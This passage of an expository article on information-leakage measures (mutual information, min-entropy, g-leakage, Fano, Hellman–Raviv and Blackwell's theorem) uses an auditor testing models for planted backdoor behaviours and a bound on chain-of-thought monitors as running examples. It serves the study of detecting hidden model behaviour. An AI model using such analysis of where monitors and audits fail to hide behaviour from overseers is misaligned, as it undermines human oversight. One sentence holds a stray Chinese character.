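| Cancer test | 0.067 bits | 0.044 bits | 0.023 bits | 0 |

The cancer test removes about a third of the initial uncertainty, and a doctor would want to know the result. Similarly, an auditor looking for a rare planted behaviour may see a warning sign that justifies a closer look, even if "no planted behaviour" remains the best guess. More evidence of this kind can also change the best guess. If gold starts at 8/10, it remains the best guess after one sky hint, but a second independent sky hint would raise the probability of moon to 64%.

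Another advantage is the chain rule, which divides uncertainty about two things into parts that add up exactly:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X)

Suppose that a model has no planted behaviour with probability 1/2, and otherwise has one of 14 equally likely behaviours. The entropy of which behaviour it has, if any, is 2.90 bits. Whether there is a behaviour accounts for 1 bit, and which one it is accounts for the other 1.90 bits on average. Min-entropy doesn't add up in this way. Whether there is a behaviour has a min-entropy of 1 bit, and which one it is, given whether there is one, has 0.90 bits. These sum to 1.90 bits, but the min-entropy of the two together is only 1 bit, since the best guess, "no planted behaviour", is right half the time.

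Mutual information follows a similar rule. The information an output gives about both parts equals the information it gives about the first, plus the information it gives about the second once the first is known. An auditor can therefore report how much of a leak concerns whether a behaviour exists and how much concerns which behaviour it is. The rule also applies to a series of outputs.

The chain rule distinguishes Shannon entropy from related measures. Alvim explains that Shannon entropy is the only function that satisfies the axioms of symmetry, continuity, a value of 1 for a fair coin, and the chain rule. If the chain rule only has to hold for independent quantities, a family of entropies satisfies the axioms, with min-entropy as a limiting case. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) compares Shannon entropy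 with the chance of a correct guess and the expected number of guesses as ways to measure leakage from programs. It reaches the related conclusion that only Shannon entropy makes leakage a measure, in the mathematical sense, on the ordered set of possible observations.

### The security objection

The usual link between entropy and attacks is a theorem about exhaustive guessing. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, considered an attacker who tries one value after another, starting with the most probable, until one works. He proved that if the entropy is at least 2 bits, then

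expected number of guesses ≥ 2^H(X) / 4 + 1

His proof fixes the expected number of guesses, A, and finds the highest entropy that a secret with this A can have. The geometric distribution, in which each value is less probable than the one before by a constant factor, has this maximum entropy. When the maximum is at least 2 bits, it is at most log₂ (A − 1) + 2. H(X) cannot exceed the maximum, so H(X) ≤ log₂ (A − 1) + 2, and solving for A gives the bound. Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy*, later determined the best inequality of this type for large entropies.

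For a random four-digit PIN, Massey's lower bound on the average number of guesses is 2,501, while the true average is about 5,000. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini cite Massey's result in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks* as the reason Shannon's measures are closely related to resistance against brute force.

An example from Smith's 2011 talk shows why he objects to relying on this average. The secret has one value with probability 1/2 and 2^999 other values with probability 2^−1000 each. An attacker who始 guesses the most likely value first is right half the time, even though the entropy is 500.5 bits. The expected number of guesses is also misleadingly high, at about 2^997, because an attacker whose first guess fails has to search through half of the remaining values on average.

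Mutual information has the same problem, because it is the difference between two such entropies. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of 2^999 + 1 values, and a program prints the true value half the time and a random wrong value otherwise. Every output leaves the attacker with the probabilities in Smith's example. The mutual information is 498.5 bits out of 999, so about half the uncertainty remains. An attacker who guesses the printed value will be right half the time, but a defender who looked only at the mutual information might conclude that the secret is safe.

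The expected number of guesses is partly at fault. Massey also proved that it has no useful upper bound in terms of entropy. For example, suppose a secret has a billion possible values. One value has all but two millionths of the probability, and the rest is spread evenly over the others. The entropy is only about 0.0001 bits, which correctly indicates that the secret is easy to guess. But the expected number of guesses is about 1,000, because in the rare cases where the first guess is wrong, the search is extremely long. Christiansen and Duffy (2012) write that the lack of an upper bound raised serious questions about Shannon entropy as a measure of how hard a secret is to guess. In this example, however, entropy is a better indicator of that than the expected number of guesses.

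Marginal guesswork avoids that average by counting the guesses an attacker needs to reach a chosen probability of success. For Smith's half-concentrated secret, one guess is enough for a 50% chance, while a 60% chance takes about 10^300 guesses. A defender can see from these two numbers that the danger is mostly in the first guess, but couldn't see it from the entropy or the average.

*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the relative merits of Shannon entropy and min-entropy as a long-standing debate in the field. Smith's example shows that high remaining entropy does not guarantee protection from a single guess. But a forecaster's expected gain from an output is still exactly the mutual information.

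## How far apart can the two measures be?

When a hidden property has many possible values, mutual information barely constrains the chance of a correct guess. The two are more closely related for a yes/no property, although the same guessing accuracy can still correspond to very different amounts of mutual information. The best-known example of how the two measures can differ is a pair of short programs.

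### More bits, but a far smaller chance

Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares two programs that each receive a random secret number. One, the all-or-nothing program, prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the last few bits of the secret (the last 9 for a 64-bit secret).

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program prints each multiple of 8 with probability 2^−64, which is 64 bits of surprise, and together these outputs occur 1/8 of the time. It prints 1 the other 7/8 of the time, which is log₂ (8/7) = 0.193 bits of surprise. The mutual information is therefore

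1/8 × 64 + 7/8 × 0.193 = 8.17 bits

The nine-bit program has 512 equally likely outputs, so its mutual information is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

An observer who sees a multiple of 8 knows the secret, while one who sees 1 still has 7/8 of the 2^64 values to choose from and will almost certainly guess wrong. Overall, the observer guesses correctly with probability 1/8 + 2^−64. The nine-bit program always leaves 2^55 equally likely values, so the chance of a correct guess is 2^−55, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion.

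| Program | Mutual information | Entropy left | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8.17 bits | 55.83 bits | just over 1/8 | 61 bits |
| Nine-bit | 9 bits | 55 bits | 2^−55 | 9 bits |

The nine-bit program leaks slightly more by mutual information, but a single guess is about 4.5 quadrillion times more likely to succeed against the all-or-nothing program. This gap grows without limit as the secret gets longer. When both programs are scaled up to an 800-bit secret, the all-or-nothing program leaks 100.17 bits of mutual information and the other leaks 101, while the chances of a correct guess are 1/8 and 2^−699, respectively. Issa and colleagues cite this pair as evidence that mutual information can be a misleading measure of how severe a leak is.

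The measures disagree because mutual information averages the number of bits learned, while posterior vulnerability averages the chance of guessing the secret correctly. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) says instead that Shannon entropy concerns the average case and min-entropy the worst case, which is not quite right because posterior vulnerability is also an average over outputs. Measured in bits, learning the whole secret counts for only about seven times as much as learning 9 bits of it, so a 1/8 chance of learning everything counts for less than learning 9 bits every time. Measured by the chance of a correct guess, learning the whole secret counts for 2^55 times as much as learning 9 bits, so even a small chance of learning everything outweighs learning 9 bits every time.

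### The same chance, but twice the bits

Two channels can also give the observer the same chance of a correct guess but different amounts of mutual information. Braun and colleagues set the channel from the secret-word example beside one whose rows contain 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in rotation:

| Secret word | Metal hint | Sky hint | Cloth hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| gold | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| moon | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
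| flag | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

If the words are equally likely, then after a metal hint gold now has probability 2/3, flag 1/3 and moon 0. The best guess is right 2/3 of the time, as in the original channel, so both channels double the chance of a correct guess and have a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. But the entropy after a hint is 0.918 bits in this channel and 1.252 bits in the original, so the mutual information is 2/3 of a bit instead of 1/3.

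The extra third of a bit comes from the cases in which the best guess is wrong. This happens a third of the time in both channels. In the original channel, the other two words are then equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. In the rotated channel, only one other word is possible, so no uncertainty remains. An observer allowed two guesses would succeed 5/6 of the time in the original channel and always in the rotated one.

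Capacity, the largest mutual information over all priors, isn't a reliable guide to guessing either. In this pair, the capacities are 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit, although the min-entropy leakage is the same. Smith had found that capacity equals min-entropy leakage for a deterministic program with equally likely secrets, but he noted that this might be a coincidence, since it doesn't extend to programs that use randomness.

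### Bounds on the guess from the remaining entropy

The measures are not completely independent, because the entropy left after an output limits how good or bad the best guess can be. Let e be the Bayes error, M the number of possible values, and h(e) the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. Fano's inequality is

H(X | Y) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂ (M − 1)

The short proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the uncertainty about X into two parts. The first is whether the best guess is right, which contributes at most h(e) bits. The second is which value is correct if the guess is wrong. The guess is wrong a fraction e of the time, and M − 1 values then remain, so this part contributes at most e × log₂ (M − 1) bits.

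By the inequality, the error must therefore be large if a lot of entropy remains. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, show that the two sides are equal exactly when, for every output, the best guess has probability 1 − e and the other values share the rest equally. The original three-word channel meets this condition, so its 1/3 bit of mutual information is the least possible for any channel that lets an observer correctly guess one of three equally likely words 2/3 of the time.

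By Fano's inequality, the chance of a correct guess is at most 13.7% for Smith's all-or-nothing program, close to the true 12.5%. For the nine-bit program, the upper bound is 15.0%, which is valid but useless as an estimate of the true chance, 2^−55.

The Hellman–Raviv bound works in the opposite direction, and guarantees that the guess is good when little entropy remains:

e ≤ H(X | Y) / 2

with the entropy in bits. Several people found versions of it independently. According to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012), Kovalevskij may have been the first, in 1965, five years before Hellman and Raviv.

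Suppose that, for one output, the best guess is wrong with probability e. The bound holds because e is at most half the entropy for each output, and averaging over outputs preserves this. If e is at most 1/2, the entropy is at least h(e), because merging all the values other than the best guess into one cannot raise it. The curve h(e) bends downwards and meets the straight line 2e at e = 0 and e = 1/2, so it lies above the line in between. If e is more than 1/2, the entropy is at least the min-entropy, log₂ (1 / (1 − e)), which is then also more than 2e.

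Once 2 bits or more remain, the bound only limits the error to at most 100%. Sason and Verdú list another bound that is still useful then: the chance of a correct guess is at least 2^−H(X | Y). The nine-bit program meets this bound exactly, because it leaves 55 bits of entropy and a 2^−55 chance of a correct guess. So if an analyst knows only that 55 bits of entropy remain about a 64-bit secret, the chance of a correct guess could be anywhere from 2^−55 to about 15%.

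Alvim describes the Fano and Hellman–Raviv bounds as rather weak and concludes that entropy and Bayes risk have no tight relation in general. Some channels meet Fano's inequality exactly, and others meet the Hellman–Raviv bound exactly when at most 1 bit of entropy remains, so the weakness is not a flaw in the proofs. Above 1 bit, Sason and Verdú cite a tighter bound that also uses only the entropy. That bound still can't narrow the range for the 64-bit secret, because the nine-bit program is already at the bottom of that range.

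### The square-root bound

A third bound concerns the improvement in the guess. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive it for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If an ideal observer's accuracy rises by some amount after seeing an output, then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(X; Y))

Here the gain is the additive leakage, and the mutual information is calculated with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. One bit is 0.693 nats. In the monitoring setting, the observer already knows the prompt, so both sides of the inequality are conditional on it.

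The proof starts from a single output. The probability of the best guess can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute differences between the posterior and prior probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to √(2D), where D is the relative entropy, the average of ln (posterior / prior) under the posterior. The average of D over all outputs is the mutual information, I. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so the average rise is at most √(2I).

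The argument gives away a factor of 2 in its first step. Probabilities add up to 1, so any rise in one value's probability comes with an equal fall spread over the others, and the best guess can gain at most half of the total change. The bound then becomes

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I(X; Y) / 2)

For example, 0.02 bits of mutual information allow a gain of at most 16.7 percentage points under the original bound and 8.3 under the tighter one. *What can Information Guess?* (Béguinot and Rioul, 2024) studies how leaks reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. For a yes/no secret with equally likely values, this reduction equals the gain in accuracy, and its limit for small leaks is also √(I/2).

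The square root matters when leaks are small, because cutting the mutual information to a hundredth only guarantees that the largest possible gain falls to a tenth.

### A fair yes/no property

Suppose a model has a planted behaviour with probability 1/2, so the initial entropy is 1 bit. For a given error e, the lowest possible mutual information is 1 − h(e), by Fano's inequality, and the highest is 1 − 2e, by the Hellman–Raviv bound. The last column gives the minimum implied by the original bound of Anwar and colleagues.

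| Guessed right | Min-entropy leakage | Lowest mutual information | Highest mutual information | Minimum from the square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.263 bits | 0.029 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 75% | 0.585 bits | 0.189 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 90% | 0.848 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.8 bits | 0.115 bits |
| 99% | 0.986 bits | 0.919 bits | 0.98 bits | 0.173 bits |

At 60% accuracy, the highest possible mutual information is almost seven times the lowest. The binary symmetric channel gives the lowest value. Its output is right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, and every output is equally weak evidence. The binary erasure channel gives the highest value. It reveals the answer with certainty 20% of the time and otherwise gives no information. The observer is right in that 20% of cases and, by guessing, in half of the remaining 80%, which also makes 60%.

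An auditor would treat these two cases very differently. With the symmetric channel, the auditor can't be certain about any model from its output. The erasure channel reveals the truth about one model in five, and the auditor knows which ones. Accuracy is the same for both channels, but mutual information is much higher for the erasure channel.

The table can also be read in reverse, from mutual information to accuracy. If the mutual information about a fair yes/no property is 0.2 bits, an ideal observer's accuracy is between 60% and about 76%. The range closes as accuracy approaches 100%, because an observer can always be right only if the outputs fully determine the property, which makes the mutual information exactly 1 bit.

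The tighter square-root bound is very close to the true minimum at 60%, where it gives 0.0289 bits and the exact figure is 0.0290. At 99% it gives only 0.69 bits, while the true minimum is 0.919. The bound is therefore most useful for weak leaks, and Fano's inequality is better for strong ones.

### When the values are not equally likely

In every row of the table, min-entropy leakage is higher than mutual information. The hidden property's values are equally likely, so its Shannon entropy and min-entropy are equal before any output is seen. Sason and Verdú prove that the min-entropy left after an output never exceeds the Shannon entropy left, so min-entropy leakage can't be smaller than mutual information.

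With an unequal prior, the order can reverse, as it did for the cancer test. In a more extreme case, an auditor expects one model in five to have a planted behaviour, and uses a test that flags every such model and a quarter of the clean ones. This test is a version of a channel that Sason and Verdú use as an example in which the Hellman–Raviv bound is exact. It flags 40% of all models, and half of those have the planted behaviour. The unflagged models are all clean. For a flagged model, "clean" is still as likely to be right as "planted", so the auditor's single best guess is right 80% of the time with or without the test, and the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the average entropy falls from 0.722 to 0.4 bits, so the mutual information is 0.322 bits. By the Hellman–Raviv bound, this is the highest mutual information a test can have with a yes/no property without improving the best guess.

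A property with many values has no such limit. Imagine that half of all models have no password in their instructions, and the other half have one of a million equally likely passwords. Asked for the password, a model that has one prints it, and a model without one prints a random password from the same list. Whichever password the observer sees, it is equally likely that the model has that password or has none. The observer's chance of guessing correctly is therefore 1/2 both before and after seeing the output. The mutual information, however, is almost 10 bits, because the observer can rule out 999,999 of the million passwords.

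### What a small number of bits rules out

The bounds show how good or bad an ideal observer's guess could be for a given number of bits. The table compares a fair yes/no property with a random four-digit PIN.

| Mutual information | Chance of guessing a fair yes/no property | Chance of guessing a random PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 bits | 50.5–55.9% | 0.0101–0.29% |
| 0.1 bits | 55–68.4% | 0.011–1.7% |
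| 1 bit | 100% | 0.02–11.4% |

With 0.01 bits of mutual information, an observer can't guess the yes/no property correctly much more than half the time on average. For the PIN, the same amount limits the chance of a correct guess to 0.29%, which is low but still 29 times the chance of a blind guess. With one bit about the PIN, the model might reveal whether the PIN is odd or even, which raises the chance to only 0.02%, or it might reveal enough for a single guess to succeed more than one time in nine.

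Neither column rules out an occasional complete leak. If the property has M equally likely values, an output that identifies the correct one provides log₂ M bits, so at most a fraction I(X; Y) / log₂ M of outputs can do this. At 0.01 bits of mutual information, one output in 100 could reveal the answer to a fair yes/no question with certainty. At 1 bit, about one output in 13 could reveal the whole PIN. If an attacker can collect outputs from many models with different PINs, such leaks may matter more than the average.

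For leaks that are small enough, a larger number of values does reduce the possible gain. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (2023) derives an approximate limit from Fano's inequality for M equally likely values, with the mutual information in bits:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 ln 2 × (M − 1) × I(X; Y)) / M

For M = 2, this approximation equals the tighter square-root bound, and for large M the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√M. But the approximation is accurate only when the gain is small compared with 1/M, the chance of a correct blind guess. For a PIN and 0.1 bits of mutual information, it limits the gain to 0.37 percentage points, whereas the exact inequality allows about 1.7. A defender who relied on the approximation would therefore underestimate the possible gain by a factor of more than four.

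Mutual information can guarantee the safety of a long secret only if it is extremely small. To be sure that a single guess at a random 64-bit key succeeds less than one time in a million, a defender who knows nothing else about the channel needs a mutual information of at most about 0.00004 bits. The nine-bit program leaks more than 200,000 times as much and is still far safer than the defender requires, but the defender can't tell this from the mutual information alone.

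A small number of bits may also be all there was to learn. If only one model in 100 has a planted behaviour, the initial entropy is 0.081 bits, so a test that always identifies those models correctly has a mutual information of 0.081 bits. For a yes/no property whose two values are equally likely, 0.081 bits would mean that an ideal observer is wrong at least 33% of the time. Judging whether a leak is small therefore requires the prior, or at least the initial entropy, as well as the number of bits.

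## What if one exact guess is not what matters?

Min-entropy leakage describes an observer who gains only by guessing the exact value of the hidden property on the first attempt. But a thief may have three attempts at a PIN or need only part of an address, and an auditor who wrongly reports a planted behaviour may cause an expensive delay. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) extended the theory to such cases in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*. They kept the prior and the channel, and added a table of what each possible action is worth to the observer.

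### From guesses to gains

This table is the gain function. It has a row for each action w and a column for each value x of the hidden property, and the entry g(w, x) is what the observer gains by taking action w when the true value is x. Before seeing any output, the observer takes the action with the highest expected gain. That expected gain is the prior g-vulnerability:

V_g(X) = the largest, over all actions w, of (the sum over all x of P(x) × g(w, x))

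After an output, the observer chooses again, using the posterior. Posterior g-vulnerability is the average result over all outputs, and as with ordinary vulnerability, the joint probabilities are enough to compute it:

V_g(X | Y) = the sum over all y of (the largest, over all actions w, of the sum over all x of P(x) × P(y | x) × g(w, x))

The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior g-vulnerability, and the additive version is the posterior minus the prior. If the actions are the possible values and the gain is 1 for the right value and 0 for any other, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

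**Several guesses.** For an observer with two guesses at the secret word, each action is a pair of words:

| Action | gold | moon | flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| name gold and moon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| name gold and flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| name moon and flag | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal priors, every pair has an expected gain of 2/3. After a hint from the original three-word channel, the best pair contains the right word 5/6 of the time, so the g-leakage is log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.32 bits, compared with a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. The hint helps this observer less because a pair was already likely to contain the right word.

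Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to be at any corner of a square whose diagonal has length 1. A guess scores 1 minus its distance from the true location, so a nearly right guess gets partial credit.

| Action | north-west | north-east | south-west | south-east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name north-west | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| name the centre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The other corners have rows like the one for north-west. Naming a corner earns 0.40 on average and naming the centre earns 0.5, so the best guess is the centre, even though the laboratory is certainly not there. If the observer learns that the laboratory is in the north, naming either northern corner earns 0.65 on average. The g-leakage is 0.37 bits, although the chance of naming the exact corner has doubled.

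**Part of the secret.** Let the secret be one of four equally likely codes, and let the observer care only about the first digit:

| Action | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say that the first digit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| say that the first digit is 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A program that prints the last digit doubles the chance of guessing the whole code, so its min-entropy leakage is 1 bit. Its g-leakage under this table is zero, because knowing the last digit doesn't help in guessing the first.

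**The option of saying nothing.** If a wrong guess costs as much as a right one earns, the observer needs a way to decline:

| Action | gold | moon | flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| name gold | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| name moon | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| name flag | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before a hint, naming a word has an expected gain of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the observer stays silent and gains 0. After a hint, the best guess is right 2/3 of the time, so its expected gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In general, if a right guess gains 1 and a wrong one loses c, guessing is better than staying silent only when the best guess has a probability above c / (1 + c).

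The ratio of the two g-vulnerabilities is undefined here because the prior g-vulnerability is zero. Rescaling the gains to 1 for a right guess, 1/2 for silence and 0 for a wrong guess leaves every decision unchanged and makes the ratio (2/3) / (1/2), whose base-2 logarithm is 0.42 bits. But other rescalings would give different numbers of bits. When wrong guesses are penalized, the difference between the two g-vulnerabilities is therefore easier to interpret, because moving the zero point doesn't change it.

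### One output, three attackers

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use an example to show how much the gain function can matter. A database contains 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program picks a user at random and prints that user's name and password.

An attacker who wants the entire database must guess a 10,000-bit secret. If the output reveals 10 of those bits, the min-entropy leakage is 10 bits, and the attacker still has almost no chance of guessing the rest.

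Another attacker wants the password of one particular user. The program prints it one time in 1,000, and otherwise the attacker has to guess blindly. The chance of success rises from 1/1,024 to

1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/1,024 = 0.00198

which is about double, so the leakage is 1.016 bits out of 10.

A third attacker would accept any user's password. Each action names a user and a password, and earns 1 if the password is that user's. The best action succeeds with probability 1/1,024 without the output, but the attacker can always succeed after seeing it, so all 10 bits leak. The min-entropy leakage of the whole database is also 10 bits, but only the g-vulnerabilities show that this attacker is now certain to succeed.

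### The 61-bit pair

Gain functions can also distinguish between channels with equal min-entropy leakage, such as two programs from Smith's 2009 paper. The all-or-nothing program from the previous section prints a random 64-bit secret if the secret is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The all-but-three program always prints the secret with its last three bits replaced by ones.

After any output of the all-but-three program, eight values remain equally likely, so a single guess succeeds with probability 1/8. That probability is only 2^−64 higher for the all-or-nothing program, so both programs have a min-entropy leakage of 61 bits out of 64.

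The lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014) set two comparisons of these programs as exercises. In one, the observer has eight guesses, which is enough to try every value the all-but-three program leaves open, so the observer always succeeds. Against the all-or-nothing program, the extra guesses barely help, because an observer who doesn't know the secret has far too many candidates to try.

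In the other exercise, a wrong guess carries a penalty and the observer may decline to guess. With the gains 1, −1 and 0 from the table above, guessing after an output of the all-but-three program has an expected gain of 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4, so the observer never guesses and gains nothing. With the all-or-nothing program, the observer can tell from the output when a guess is safe, and guessing only then gives an expected gain of 1/8.

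| | All-but-three | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 61 bits |
| Success with one guess | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Success with three guesses | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Success with eight guesses | 100% | 12.5% |
| Expected gain when errors cost 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mutual information | 61 bits | 8.17 bits |

Even a small penalty can make a program useless to the observer. If a wrong guess carries a penalty of c, a guess against the all-but-three program has an average gain of (1 − 7c) / 8, which is zero or less once c reaches 1/7. An attacker could easily face a larger penalty if one wrong password would trigger an alarm.

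Mutual information does separate the programs, ranking the all-but-three program as far leakier. That ranking is right for an attacker with eight guesses, but an attacker who must not guess wrong would rather have the output of the all-or-nothing program. A defender worried about the second attacker would therefore pick the wrong program by relying on mutual information.

### A rare hidden property

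An auditor often faces a property that is probably absent. Suppose that 1% of models have a planted behaviour, and that a test raises an alarm for 90% of those models and for 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 585 models that raise an alarm, 90 have the behaviour, so an alarm raises the probability of the behaviour from 1% to 15.4%. As with the cancer test, the best guess is still "clean", so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

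The mutual information is 0.033 bits, or about 41% of the initial uncertainty. It is the difference between the entropy before the test, 0.0808 bits, and the weighted average entropy afterwards, 0.0476 bits. The entropy afterwards is 0.619 bits for a model with an alarm and 0.012 bits for one without.

Neither figure tells the auditor whether to use the test. For that, the auditor needs to know the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that clearing a model with the behaviour costs 20 times as much as investigating a clean one. It is natural to write this as a table of losses, which the auditor tries to keep low:

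| Action | Planted behaviour | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| investigate | 0 | 1 |
| clear | 20 | 0 |

Without the test, clearing every model costs 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 per model on average, and investigating every model costs 0.99. The auditor clears them all. With the test, the auditor investigates after an alarm and clears the rest, at an average cost of

0.0495 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.0695

The test cuts the expected loss by about two-thirds even though it never changes the best guess. Investigating is worthwhile whenever the probability of the behaviour is above 1/21, or 4.8%, and an alarm raises the probability well above that threshold.

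The test's value depends on the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm. If the ratio is below 5.5, the auditor should clear every model whatever the test shows. If it is above about 940, the auditor should investigate every model. In both cases the test is worthless because its result changes no decision. The test reduces expected loss most when the ratio is 99, where an auditor without the test would be indifferent between clearing and investigating.

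Now take a more cautious test, which detects only half of the planted behaviours but never raises a false alarm. Both standard measures favour it:

| | Detects 90%, 5% false alarms | Detects 50%, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess right | 99% | 99.5% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 | 0.007 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.033 bits | 0.035 bits |
| Expected cost per model | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The cautious test misses 50 planted behaviours in 10,000 models, and the other test misses 10. When each miss does this much harm, the 40 extra misses outweigh the 495 false alarms. Choosing the test with more bits, by either measure, would therefore lead to about 44% more total harm.

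### Shannon's measure as a member of the family

The number of actions doesn't have to be finite. Let each action be a complete forecast, which assigns a probability q(x) to every possible value, and let the gain be the logarithmic score log₂ q(x). Three of the infinitely many rows for the secret word are:

| Forecast for gold, moon, flag | gold | moon | flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
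| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | −0.58 | −2.58 | −2.58 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The g-vulnerability is then the forecaster's best expected score, which is −H(X) before an output and −H(X | Y) after it. The additive leakage is the difference between them, I(X; Y). A gain function with logarithmic rewards therefore produces Shannon mutual information, just as a gain of 1 for a correct guess produces ordinary vulnerability.

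In their later work on axioms, Alvim and colleagues describe the same construction with losses. They also include the expected number of guesses, where an action is an order in which to try the values and the loss is the position of the true value in that order.

They also conclude that a nonnegative measure of vulnerability is a g-vulnerability exactly when it is continuous and convex. Continuity means that a tiny change in the probabilities can't cause a jump in the measure. Convexity means that an observer who learns which of two distributions a secret came from is, on average, at least as well off as one who knows only the mixture.

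The reason is easiest to see for a yes/no property. The expected gain of any fixed action, plotted against the probability of "yes", is a straight line. The observer picks the action with the highest expected gain at each probability, so the best expected gain follows the upper edge of these lines, which is a convex curve. Conversely, any convex curve is the upper edge of its tangents, and each tangent can serve as the expected gain of an action.

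A simple safety threshold fails this test. Suppose a defender scores a secret as 1 (exposed) if some value has a probability of at least 2/3, and as 0 (safe) otherwise. A yes/no secret with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 scores 1. Suppose the output then lowers the likelier value's probability to 0.6 three-quarters of the time and raises it to 1 the rest of the time. The average score falls from 1 to 1/4, so the leak appears to make the secret safer. Alvim and colleagues prove that, for measures that average over outputs, convexity is equivalent to the requirement that observing the output never lowers vulnerability.

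### When one channel leaks more for every purpose

The ranking of two channels can depend on the gain function, but sometimes channel A is at least as leaky as channel B under every prior and every gain function. This happens exactly when an observer can reproduce B's output by adding noise to A's. Whether this is possible depends only on the two channels' tables.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a small example, which could describe a test with three readings:

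| | Alarm | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If a clerk replaces each "unclear" with "alarm" or "clear" on the toss of a coin, the test then has two readings and is right 75% of the time. Nobody can recover the original test from the clerk's version. With equal priors, an alarm raises the probability of the behaviour to 6/7 in the original test but only to 3/4 in the clerk's. Adding more noise mixes outputs together, which can only average their posteriors, so it can't raise 3/4 to 6/7.

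One half of the theorem follows from this picture. An observer who sees the original readings can imitate the clerk, then act as they would if they had only the clerk's report. The readings are therefore at least as valuable as the report, whatever the observer's goal is.

The other half is harder, because it starts from gains and has to produce the noise. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014) prove it geometrically in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering*. Call the channels A and B, and suppose that no noise turns B into A. The proof then constructs a gain function under which A leaks more:

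1. Write each table as a single long list of numbers, so that it becomes a point in space. The tables that an observer can produce from B by adding noise form a convex set, and A lies outside it.
2. A flat surface therefore separates A from the set. In numbers, there is a coefficient for each entry such that the weighted sum of entries is larger for A than for any table in the set.
3. Use these coefficients as a gain function, with the outputs of A as the actions. With equal priors, an observer of A who takes the action named by the output earns A's weighted sum divided by the number of values.
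4. Any strategy for an observer of B amounts to adding noise to B, so it earns less.

The result is older than quantitative information flow. Blackwell (1951) proved it for two hidden values in *Comparison of Experiments*, a paper on statistical procedures, and left open whether it held in general. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with proving it for finitely many outcomes, and then proved it without that restriction. Alvim and colleagues proved the easy half for g-leakage in 2012 and conjectured the other half, which McIver and colleagues then proved.

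For a yes/no property, Blackwell showed that one test is at least as good as another for every purpose if it can match or beat the other's miss rate at every false-alarm rate. Neither of the two tests for planted behaviour meets this condition. Adding noise to the 90% test can't remove its false alarms without removing all its alarms. The cautious test can reach a 5% false-alarm rate if the auditor also flags 5% of the models it passes, but it then detects at most 52.5% of planted behaviours. The choice between the tests therefore depends on the prior and on how serious each kind of error is.

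For programs without randomness, a comparison by one of the standard measures is enough. If one program leaks no more than another under every prior, measured by any one of mutual information, min-entropy leakage or the expected number of guesses, then its output is a function of the other's. For example, a program that prints a person's country of birth never leaks more than one that also prints the state for people born in the US. If a program separates two values that another merges, it leaks more under a prior concentrated on those two values, because only its output reveals which one is the secret.

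Randomness breaks this agreement. McIver and colleagues give two channels, written here with the secret words, in which each cell lists the probabilities of the possible hints:

| Secret word | Two-hint channel | Three-hint channel |
|---|---|---|
| gold | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| moon | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| flag | 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

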